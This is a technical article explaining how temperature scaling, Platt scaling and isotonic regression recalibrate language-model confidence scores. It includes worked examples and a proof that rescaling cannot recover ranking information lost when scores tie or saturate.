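# Post-hoc calibration of language-model confidence: what temperature scaling and Platt scaling can and cannot recover from compressed scores

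## Confidence scores, and the difference between calibration and discrimination

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained model's confidence scores without changing the model. A confidence score is a number that accompanies a prediction and is meant to indicate how likely the prediction is to be correct. For example, if it rains on only half of the days for which a weather forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, anyone who has kept a record can correct the forecasts by reading "80%" as "50%". Researchers now do the same for large language models, which can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. They collect answers whose correctness they know and fit a function, called the calibration map, that turns each raw score into the share of correct answers observed at that score. They then apply the map to every later score. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are two standard ways to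 fit this map.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists several uses for a confidence score: a system can withhold a doubtful answer, check it against an outside source, or pass the question to a stronger model or a human expert. All of these require scores that differ between good and bad answers, but language models' scores often crowd together near the top of the scale. How much a calibration map can repair this depends on whether the crowding has destroyed the order of the scores or only shrunk the distances between them.

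### Where a score comes from

Suppose someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and it correctly answers 1869. There are three common ways to attach a confidence score to that answer.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The prompt requests a number from 0 to 100, and the model writes, for example, "Confidence: 95" after its answer. This is called verbalized confidence, and it works even when the user can see only the model's text. Wang and Zhang point out that the number may reflect a communication style learned in training more than the actual chance of error, and it can shift with the wording of the prompt. The whole procedure for obtaining the score is called elicitation, which includes the prompt, the scale, the decoding (the rule for choosing each next piece of text) and the way the researcher reads the output.

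A second source of confidence scores is the probabilities from which the model generates its text. A language model works in tokens, short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it writes "18" with probability 0.98 and then "69" with probability 0.50, the probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.49. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take the n-th root for an answer of n tokens, which here gives √0.49 = 0.70. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and exponentiating the result gives the same number. Such scores vary almost continuously. They also measure fluency, so a true statement phrased unusually gets a low score. Many commercial providers do not release token probabilities.

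The last source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated samples. The user asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the decoding, and counts how often each answer appears. If 1869 comes back six times, 1859 three times and 1871 once, the score of 1869 is 6/10 = 0.6. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates its consistency score the same way. For longer answers, *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language-inference model to decide which ones mean the same thing. The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, and a mistake that the model repeats every time gets a perfect score. The scores are also coarse, because ten samples allow at most ten different values. *How Uncertainty Estimation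 Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this limit as one reason for judging such scores by their order.

One answer has now received confidence scores of 95%, 70% and 60%. The answer is right, but we can't tell from one right answer which score is best. Confidence scores can only be judged over many answers, and they have two separate properties to judge, calibration and discrimination.

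### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is *calibrated* if P(correct | score = q) = q for every value q in use. For example, 80% of the answers that get 0.8 are correct. A score has good *discrimination* if correct answers tend to get higher values than incorrect ones, even if those values don't match the actual rates of correctness.

A model can easily be calibrated without discriminating between its correct and incorrect answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a hypothetical Model A that reports 90% confidence on every question and answers 90% of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to double-check, because right and wrong answers get the same score. The paper's hypothetical Model B gives 95% confidence to its correct answers and 60% to its incorrect ones, and is right 80% of the time.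 Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident, but a user can identify every error from its scores.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a participant gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The participant's discrimination is perfect, but calibration is very poor because answers rated at 99% are always wrong. A calibration map does the most good in this case, and it only has to replace 99% with 0%.

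Calibration and discrimination are also largely independent in real models. Tao and colleagues measured both for 80 language models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and found that the correlation between them was generally low. It was close to zero for scores that a second model inferred from hedging words such as "probably". Choosing a model for its calibration is therefore a poor way to get one whose confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

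### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives five answers a score of 90, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a score of 60, and two of those are right. These results are enough to compute all the usual measures.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similar scores, weighted by group size. The group at 90 has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.10, and the group at 60 has an accuracy of 40%, a gap of 0.20, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. With finer scores, the analyst must first divide the scale into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A more serious defect is that ECE can improve when the scores become less informative. If all ten scores become 60, ECE falls to zero because accuracy is also 60%,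 even though the scores no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Cacioli's two models show the same effect. Model A has an ECE of 0, while Model B, the more useful one, has an ECE of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. The four correct answers at 90 contribute 0.01 each and the incorrect one 0.81; the two correct answers at 60 contribute 0.16 each and the three incorrect ones 0.36 each. The sum is 2.25 and the Brier score 0.225. It splits exactly into three parts:

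Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap averaged over the groups, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025. *Resolution* is the squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Both groups are 0.2 away from the overall accuracy of 0.6, so resolution is 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is then 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before. If every score becomes 60, reliability and resolution both drop to zero and the Brier score rises to 0.24. This increase reflects the lost resolution, which ECE does not measure, but the Brier score alone cannot show whether a bad value comes from poor calibration or poor resolution.

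*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not measure calibration. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting one half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that the correct answer of the pair has the higher confidence, which a coin flip wins half the time and a perfect score always wins. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. In 12 of them the correct answer has 90 and the incorrect one 60, in 2 the scores are reversed, and in 10 they are equal, so AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24 = 0.71. Many papers define AUROC with a strict "greater than", which makes no difference when there are no ties but would give this model 12/24, no better than chance.

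The *risk-coverage curve* describes selective prediction, in which the system answers only when the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With the threshold at 90, the model covers half of the questions at a risk of 0.2; with the threshold at 60, it covers all of them at a risk of 0.4. No threshold gives a coverage between these two, because tied answers pass or fail together. An operator who wants a coverage of 0.7 has to pick two of the five answers at 60 at random. This adds 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 expected errors to the one already there, so the expected risk is 2.2/7 = 0.31. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) uses this calculation and warns against sorting tied answers by correctness. That would put the two correct answers first and report a risk of 1/7 = 0.14, which no operator could achieve without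 knowing beforehand which answers were correct. A common summary of the curve is the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk as coverage grows one answer at a time; lower is better.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a pure ranking measure such as AUROC is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment than calibrated scores. This is reasonable where a person reads a single score as a probability, or where a decision weighs it against a cost. It is less convincing where the aim is to remove errors. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the confidence signal was well calibrated, but at an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as for the ten answers above, the system had to discard 52% of its correct answers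 to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%. The exact percentages depend on how the simulation distributes the scores, but the losses came from weak discrimination.

### Three kinds of compression

Two sets of compressed scores can look alike on a histogram but differ greatly in how much information they keep about which answers are correct. In the example here, a model scores the same ten answers in four different ways. Answers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 are correct, and the other four are incorrect. The ECE calculation groups the first five answers together and the last five together, and the risk-coverage calculation orders tied answers at random.

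| Scores for answers 1 to 10 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out: 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 35, 25, 15 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Compression without ties: 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Compression with ties: 95 five times, then 90 five times | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Saturation: 100 ten times | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

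In *compression without ties*, the scores sit between 90 and 99 and are badly overconfident, but they are still ten different numbers in the original order, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve are the same as for the spread-out list. In *compression with ties*, answers of different reliability share a score. Answer 1 is right and answer 4 is wrong, but both have 95. The ECE and Brier score are about as bad as for the compressed list without ties, so neither measure can be used to tell the two lists apart. *Saturation* is the extreme case of ties, in which nearly all answers receive the top value or values. A single lower score can make saturation look less severe. If answer 10 had received 90 instead of 100, AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.63, even though the other nine answers would be no easier to tell apart.

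Tied scores are common in practice. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six language models for confidence on a scale of 101 values and found that each model's three most frequent numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its responses.

A calibration map can completely restore the spread-out list from the compressed list without ties by sending 99 to 95, 98 to 90 and so on down to 90, which becomes 15. For the list with ties, the map can send 95 to 80 and 90 to 40, the observed accuracies. ECE then drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.20, but AUROC stays at 0.71 because answers 1 and 4 share a score and the map must give them the same new one. For the saturated list, the map can only change every 100 to 60. The result is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.50, like Model A with lower accuracy.

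The claim under examination generalizes from these lists: rescaling can undo compression that creates no ties, but it cannot restore order lost through ties or saturation. In April 2026, Cacioli made this claim about language models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, writing, "No post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted." The small open models in the study gave nearly every answer a confidence of 95 or more. Cacioli classed this as a failure of validity rather than calibration, arguing that elicitation had already erased the order among the answers.

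## How temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression work

Methods for fitting a calibration map differ mainly in the family of functions they choose from, such as curves with one adjustable parameter or step functions with dozens of steps. The analyst labels each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect, then picks the function in the family whose outputs best match the labels.

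Platt scaling and temperature scaling are easiest to understand in terms of log-odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39. The formula is logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.95 has 2.94 and 0.99 has 4.60. Log-odds stretch the top of the scale, where language models put most of their confidence scores. The step from 0.94 to 0.99 is almost nine times as large in log-odds as the step from 0.60 to 0.65.

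### Platt scaling

John Platt devised his method for support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes and output a signed distance from it. A distance of 1.7 is not a probability, so Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, passed it through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

calibrated score = σ(a·s + b)

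Here s is the raw score, a sets how steeply the output rises with s, and b moves the whole curve up or down. For a language model, s can be the confidence score itself or its log-odds, which usually works better.

The fit minimizes the negative log-likelihood, also called log loss. This is the sum over all labelled answers of −[t·ln q + (1 − t)·ln(1 − q)], where q is the calibrated score and t the mark. An incorrect answer adds 0.92 to the sum if its calibrated score is 0.6 and 4.6 if it is 0.99, so confident errors dominate the sum.

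In a small sample, every correct answer may score higher than every incorrect one. The loss then keeps falling as the slope a grows, and the fitted curve approaches a step from 0 to 1. Platt prevented this by moving the targets away from 0 and 1. With N₊ correct and N₋ incorrect answers, a correct answer gets the target (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1, and an incorrect one gets 1/(N₋ + 2) instead of 0. For six correct and four incorrect answers, the targets are 7/8 = 0.875 and 1/6 ≈ 0.17. With thousands of answers, they are practically 1 and 0.

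*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) proves that this loss is convex, so a suitable algorithm always reaches the minimum. It also shows that exactly one pair (a, b) attains the minimum unless all the scores are equal, in which case many pairs do, and each assigns every answer the average target as its probability. Platt scaling of a completely saturated model therefore recovers only the model's overall accuracy, slightly smoothed. The note also corrects an error in Platt's published pseudo-code, which used the last answer's target for all answers when calculating the loss.

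Why a sigmoid? One justification assumes that the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁, that those of incorrect answers follow one with mean μ₀, and that both have the same variance v. Let π be the overall accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with score s is correct are

ln(π/(1 − π)) + [(s − μ₀)² − (s − μ₁)²]/(2v)

When we multiply out the squares, the two s² terms cancel, leaving a straight line in s with slope a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/v and intercept b = (μ₀² − μ₁²)/(2v) + ln(π/(1 − π)). Platt's formula is the sigmoid of this line. The slope is steep if the two groups of scores are far apart relative to their spread. A score halfway between the two means maps to exactly the overall accuracy.

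If the variances differ, the s² term remains and the curve reverses direction at some point, so a higher score can mean a lower chance of being correct. Platt gave this as one reason not to fit two separate normal distributions. He credited the equal-variance version to Hastie and Tibshirani, but his own reason for using a sigmoid was that the score distributions of his support vector machines looked exponential, and two exponential distributions also lead to a sigmoid. Verbalized scores that pile up on a few round numbers are neither normal nor exponential. Platt's formula is just a convenient two-parameter curve for such scores, and checking whether it fits requires labelled data.

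The labelled answers used for calibration should not come from the classifier's training data. A support vector machine places many of its training examples at a distance of exactly 1 from the boundary, but new examples won't follow this pattern, so Platt recommended holding out 30% of the data or using cross-validation. Calibrating a finished language model requires new questions similar to those the system will be asked later.

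### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, simplified Platt's method to a single number and extended it to many classes. A neural classifier produces a vector z of raw values, called logits, with one entry per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each entry and dividing by the sum. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number T beforehand:

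calibrated probabilities = softmax(z/T)

Suppose the logits for three classes are 3, 1 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. As T grows, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. The largest logit stays the largest at every temperature, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The analyst chooses the T with the lowest log loss on the labelled data. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next token, uses the same formula but is not fitted to labelled answers.

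A verbalized confidence comes as one number, c, for two outcomes, correct and incorrect. The softmax over two classes is the sigmoid of the difference between their logits, and that difference is logit(c). Temperature scaling then reduces to

calibrated score = σ(logit(c)/T)

For a single confidence score, temperature scaling is Platt scaling of the log-odds with a = 1/T and b = 0. With T = 2, it takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

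### The two maps on forty answers

Suppose a model has answered forty questions and stated a confidence of 95%, 80% or 60% for each. It is overconfident by 25 to 30 percentage points at all three values. The table gives the scores after temperature scaling and after Platt scaling of the log-odds, both fitted to labels of exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Observed accuracy | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
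|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 70% | 67% | 71% |
| 80% | 10 | 50% | 58% | 47% |
| 60% | 10 | 30% | 52% | 32% |

The best temperature is 4.28, and the best Platt parameters are a = 0.64 and b = −1.02. Platt scaling comes within about three points of the observed accuracy at every score. Temperature scaling is also close at 95, the score given to half of the answers, but misses by 22 points at 60. On these forty answers, ECE falls from 0.28 to 0.09 with temperature scaling and to 0.02 with Platt scaling. Using Platt's softened targets would change the last column only slightly, to 69%, 48% and 34%.

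Temperature scaling cannot correct the 60% score because no temperature moves a score across 50%. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, which stay 0 when divided by T. A score above 50% has positive log-odds, which stay positive, so 60% can move towards 50% but never reach the calibrated value of 30%. If all stated scores are above 50% and overall accuracy is below 50%, temperature scaling therefore cannot reduce ECE below the difference between 50% and the accuracy.

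Flach, in a tutorial on classifier calibration, distinguishes overconfidence that requires moving probabilities towards the centre from miscalibration that requires moving them all in the same direction. Temperature scaling can correct only the first. If the model in the table stated 20% for a later answer, the fitted temperature would raise it to 42%, although the model has been too confident at every value observed so far. The Platt map would lower it to 13%. No data support either figure at that end of the scale, but the Platt figure at least continues the observed pattern. The term b also makes the average calibrated score equal the accuracy on the labelled data, which is 55% here, whereas the temperature-scaled scores average 61%.

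Temperature scaling cannot move a single stated confidence across one half, but when it is applied to a whole vector of logits, it can lower the leading class's probability towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes. In the example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 4 lowers that probability from 0.84 to 0.48.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a curve that never gives a higher raw score a lower output, without assuming a formula for it. Of all such curves, it chooses the one with the smallest total squared difference from the marks, and therefore the best Brier score on the labelled data. Allikivi and Kull (2019), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Isotonic Calibration*, add that it is also the most likely monotonic curve given those data. The technique dates from the 1950s, and Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced it to classifier calibration in 2002.

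The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm is the usual way to compute isotonic regression. It goes through the answers from the lowest score to the highest and merges neighbours whenever the lower-scored one has the higher value. For example, six answers might have scores of 60, 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95 and marks of 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1.

1. The algorithm starts with 0 at score 60, then 1 at 70 and 1 at 80. These values never decrease, so it leaves them alone.
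2. At 85 the mark is 0, which is lower than the 1 at 80. The algorithm pools the two answers and gives both their average, 1/2.
3. The new block at 1/2 is now lower than the 1 at 70. The algorithm pools again, this time three answers with marks of 1, 1 and 0, and their average is 2/3. The block to the left has 0, so the order is right.
4. The marks at 90 and 95 are both 1, which is higher than 2/3, so there is nothing left to pool.

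The finished map sends 60 to 0, sends 70, 80 and 85 to 2/3, and sends 90 and 95 to 1. An implementation may use a flat step or a straight line between labelled scores. If several answers share a raw score, as is usual with verbalized scores, the algorithm first averages their marks and weights that average by the number of answers. For the forty answers above, the averages are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. These already increase with the score, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged and its ECE on those answers is zero.

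In the six-point example, the fitted map assigns the same probability to 70, 80 and 85, creating ties where the raw scores had none. It also outputs 0 at 60 based on one answer, and 1 at the top based on two. A single later error at 95 would have an infinite log loss. For this reason, *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) recommends replacing outputs of 0 and 1 with a small ε and 1 − ε.

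### Histogram binning and beta calibration

Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2001, is simpler still. The analyst divides the scale into intervals, say ten of equal width or ten with equally many answers, and replaces every score in an interval with the observed accuracy there. The outputs need not increase from one bin to the next, so if answers scored between 80 and 90 are less accurate than those scored between 70 and 80, the map reverses their order. Isotonic regression also replaces the scores in each interval with the observed accuracy, but it sets the interval boundaries from the data and forbids such reversals.

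Beta calibration is a more flexible variant of Platt scaling for scores that are already between 0 and 1. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, observed that Platt's formula suits normally distributed scores, but classifiers such as naive Bayes distort scores differently. They assumed beta distributions, which are limited to values from 0 to 1, and derived the formula σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + d) for a score s. This is Platt scaling of the log-odds when a = b, and temperature scaling when d = 0 as well. It leaves scores unchanged when a = b = 1 and d = 0. Unequal a and b let it correct scores near 1 more strongly than scores near 0.

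No values of a and b make Platt scaling leave raw probabilities unchanged, because σ(a·s + b) is never a straight line from 0 to 1. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that it can therefore spoil scores that were already calibrated. In their simulations, it corrected an underconfident classifier well but did little for an overconfident one, since a sigmoid of the raw score tends to push probabilities away from the middle. Beta calibration treated both classifiers almost identically. Language-model scores are mostly too high, so it is better to convert them to log-odds before fitting Platt's two parameters. A slope a below 1 then pulls the scores toward the middle.

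### When the score arrives as text

These formulas come from work on classifiers that output real numbers with many digits. A model that writes its confidence as text can write "100", which is a probability of 1 and has infinite log-odds, so no finite temperature changes it. Analysts usually handle this by clipping, which means replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number before taking the logarithm.

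The clipping value strongly affects the scaled confidence. With the temperature of 4.28 fitted above, a stated 100% becomes 78% if clipped to 0.995 and 96% if clipped to 0.999999. The clipping value also affects the fit itself, because a wrong answer at 0.999999 has a log loss of 13.8 before any scaling, which pulls the temperature up. For confidence stated in whole percentages, 0.995 is a natural choice because it lies halfway between 99% and 100%, whereas clipping at 0.99 would merge the two. Anyone who publishes a temperature for verbalized confidence should publish the clipping value with it. Isotonic regression and histogram binning don't need clipped inputs because they never take the input's logarithm.

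Temperature scaling can also go wrong when the model writes a probability for each possible label, such as "positive: 0.99, negative: 0.01", and these probabilities replace the logits in the formula. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) call this re-softmaxing in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, because the softmax is applied to values that are already probabilities. Logits can differ by any amount, but probabilities differ by at most 1, so the softmax flattens the distribution. For K labels and a temperature of 1, each output must lie between 1/(K − 1 + e) and e/(K − 1 + e). With two labels, that range is about 0.27 to 0.73. With sixty, a label to which the model gave 100% ends up at 4.4%.

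Their remedy is to undo the softmax first, using the logarithm of each written probability in place of its logit. Adding the same constant to all the logarithms makes no difference because the softmax cancels it. Temperature scaling then amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum. A temperature of 1 leaves a list unchanged if it already adds up to 1. The division also corrects lists with the wrong sum, which were common when the Mixtral model had to distribute probability over sixty labels and only 58% of its lists added up to 1. Written zeros still need clipping, which the published code does by adding 10⁻⁹ to every probability before taking the logarithm.

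The evidence that the remedy improves calibration is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, six emotions, and sixty kinds of request to a voice assistant. Scaling the written probabilities directly, which they advise against, gave a lower log loss than the remedy in all nine combinations of model and task, and a lower ECE in five. They still consider direct scaling an incorrect calibration procedure, because the second softmax makes the probabilities underconfident and the fit then has to compensate with an extreme temperature. Fitted temperatures were between 0.16 and 0.37 with direct scaling and between 0.64 and 1.75 with the remedy.

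This is a good reason not to read direct scaling's temperature as a measure of overconfidence, but it is a weaker objection to the calibrated scores themselves. With two labels, direct scaling turns p into σ((2p − 1)/T), which is Platt scaling of the raw probability with a = 2/T and b = −1/T. This is a legitimate calibration map, but it cannot leave well-calibrated scores unchanged. It also limits how high a score can go, so at the temperature of 0.30 fitted to one model's scores on film reviews, a stated 100% becomes 97%. That limit suits a model that is right 93.5% of the time.

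The treatment of zeros probably explains much of the difference in log loss. When the model gave the true label a probability of 0, the loss is about 13 with the remedy at a temperature of 1.6 and about 6 with direct scaling at 0.16. A constant larger than 10⁻⁹ might remove much of this difference, but the published comparison doesn't test other values.

### How many labelled answers each method needs

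A map with more adjustable numbers can follow more shapes, but it also follows more of the accidents in a small sample.

| Method | Calibration map | Fitted numbers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(c)/T) | 1 | Cannot move a single score across one half |
| Platt scaling | σ(a·s + b) | 2 | Only one S-shaped curve |
| Beta calibration | σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + d) | 3 | Still a limited family of curves |
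| Histogram binning | Observed accuracy in each bin | One per bin | Ties within bins, and possible reversals between them |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing steps | Up to one per distinct score | Overfits small samples and creates ties |

Forty answers are too few to fit even one parameter reliably. By the usual large-sample formula, the fitted 1/T in the example is 0.23 with a standard error of 0.15, so temperatures from 2.6 to 12 are within one standard error. The Platt slope is 0.64 with a standard error of 0.32. With a thousand answers in the same proportions, the standard errors shrink to a fifth, and the temperature range narrows to 3.8 to 4.9. A few hundred to a thousand labelled answers are therefore a reasonable minimum for one- or two-parameter methods on scores like these.

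Binning and isotonic regression estimate the accuracy of each step from only the answers on that step. The 30% at a stated confidence of 60 comes from ten answers and has a standard error of 14 points. Reducing the error to 4 points for a step with 80% accuracy takes a hundred answers, or a thousand for ten equally full bins. Verbalized scores rarely fill bins equally, and the sparse lower end of the scale needs the most extra labelling. Kull and colleagues say that practitioners often choose a logistic curve instead because isotonic regression tends to overfit smaller datasets. If the model uses only three or four values and each has hundreds of answers, overfitting is much less of a concern, and it is hard to do better than using the observed accuracies directly.

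### What Guo and colleagues measured, and what came after

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on many kinds of classifier. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while neural networks were well calibrated before either method was applied. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that neural networks were no longer well calibrated. Larger networks were more accurate but also more overconfident, and ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

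"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared the calibration methods on 15 combinations of network and image dataset and on four text classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. It had the lowest ECE in ten of the 15 image combinations. On text, it was competitive but never the best. On a two-way sentiment task, it reduced ECE from 6.6% to 1.8%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 1.7%. On a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already below 1%, temperature scaling increased it very slightly.

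The more flexible versions gained little. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, learned nearly the same multiplier for every class and so behaved much like temperature scaling. Matrix scaling mixes all the logits and needs 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 validation images, it raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 25.5%. The success of a single temperature shows that these networks' confidence errors were mostly of one kind, predictions that were too sharp overall. It is weaker evidence that temperature scaling will work on language models' verbalized scores, which are not logits and can be too high even when they are below one half.

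Later researchers mostly tried to add flexibility without losing the stability of temperature scaling. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes two such attempts. One takes a weighted average of predictions at three temperatures (a fitted temperature, 1 and infinity), with the weights also fitted. The other uses a broader family of functions that keep the order of the classes within each prediction, so the top answer stays the same. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate why one temperature may not be enough. In their simulated problem with three classes, temperature scaling improved calibration in part of the range and worsened it elsewhere, because the classes needed different corrections.

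## The mathematical argument that lost order cannot be restored

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning all turn a raw score s into a new score g(s), using no information about the answer except s. This is enough to prove what rescaling can and cannot do.

Consider a model whose answers fall into five equally large groups with accuracies of 95%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 35%, so that overall accuracy is 70%. Suppose that nothing else about an answer would help to predict whether it is right. Three elicitation procedures, A, B and C, give these scores:

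| Group | True accuracy | Scores in A | Scores in B | Scores in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 85% | 98 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 75% | 97 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 60% | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 35% | 95 | 90 | 95 |

A compresses the five groups into five points of the scale but keeps them apart. B ties the first four groups and separates only the last. C is completely saturated.

### An increasing map leaves the ranking alone

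A map is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always gets a higher new score. Temperature scaling has this property at every temperature, and Platt scaling has it whenever the fitted slope a is positive.

AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect answer. If the correct answer has score s and the incorrect one has score t, the pair counts 1 when s > t, one half when s = t, and 0 when s < t. Rescaling with a strictly increasing function g keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal, so every pair counts the same as before and AUROC stays exactly the same.

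The same reasoning covers selective prediction. An operator who accepts every answer with a raw score of at least τ can accept the same answers after rescaling by moving the threshold to g(τ). Conversely, any threshold on the new scale accepts the same answers as a raw threshold set at the lowest raw score it accepts, because every answer with that raw score or a higher one also passes. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers the operator accepts, so the two scales offer the same risk-coverage points. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves this for verbalized confidence.

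Score set A allows a coverage of 20% at a risk of 5%, 40% at 10%, 60% at 15%, 80% at 21% and 100% at 30%. Ideal calibration replaces the scores 99, 98, 97, 96 and 95 with 95, 85, 75, 60 and 35. After calibration, an operator who wants a coverage of 60% sets the threshold at 75 instead of 97 and still gets a risk of 15%.

Calibration gives the operator a meaningful threshold. Shen says that a calibrated threshold of 0.9 means an accuracy of about 90% among the accepted answers. Strictly, it guarantees at least 90%, because the accepted answers include those with higher scores. In the example, answers at the threshold of 75 are right 75% of the time, while all accepted answers together are right 85% of the time.

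Results on real data closely match the theorem. When *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to models' reported probabilities, AUROC changed by at most 0.003. Any change probably occurred only because the study fitted separate maps to different parts of the data.

### Tied answers stay tied under every map

Rescaling applies a function g to each raw score, and a function has one output for each input. If two answers both have a raw score of 95, both receive g(95), whatever the shape of g. Rescaling can therefore reduce the number of distinct scores but never increase it.

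Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, point out that a score with V distinct values gives the operator at most V operating points, however well it ranks the answers. Score set B has two: 80% coverage at 21% risk and 100% coverage at 30% risk. Score set C has only the second.

With A, an operator can automate 40% of the answers at a risk of 10%. With B, the operator has to choose half of the answers scored 95 at random, and the expected risk stays at 21%. Ideal calibration changes all of these scores from 95 to 79, which matches the group's accuracy, but the operator still cannot tell which half of the answers is more reliable.

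### The lowest Brier score a map can reach

AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't reward calibration, so it is worth asking how far rescaling can improve the Brier score, which does. Take all answers with one raw score and call their accuracy c. If the map gives them the new score q, their average squared error is

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term doesn't contain q, so no choice of map affects it. The first term reaches its minimum, zero, when q = c. The best possible map therefore replaces each raw score with the accuracy observed at that score, and the best attainable Brier score is the average of c(1 − c) over all answers.

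For A, this average is (0.0475 + 0.1275 + 0.1875 + 0.24 + 0.2275)/5 = 0.166. In B, the answers at 95 have an accuracy of 78.75%, so the average is 0.8 × 0.7875 × 0.2125 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.179. In C, every answer is at the same level, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210.

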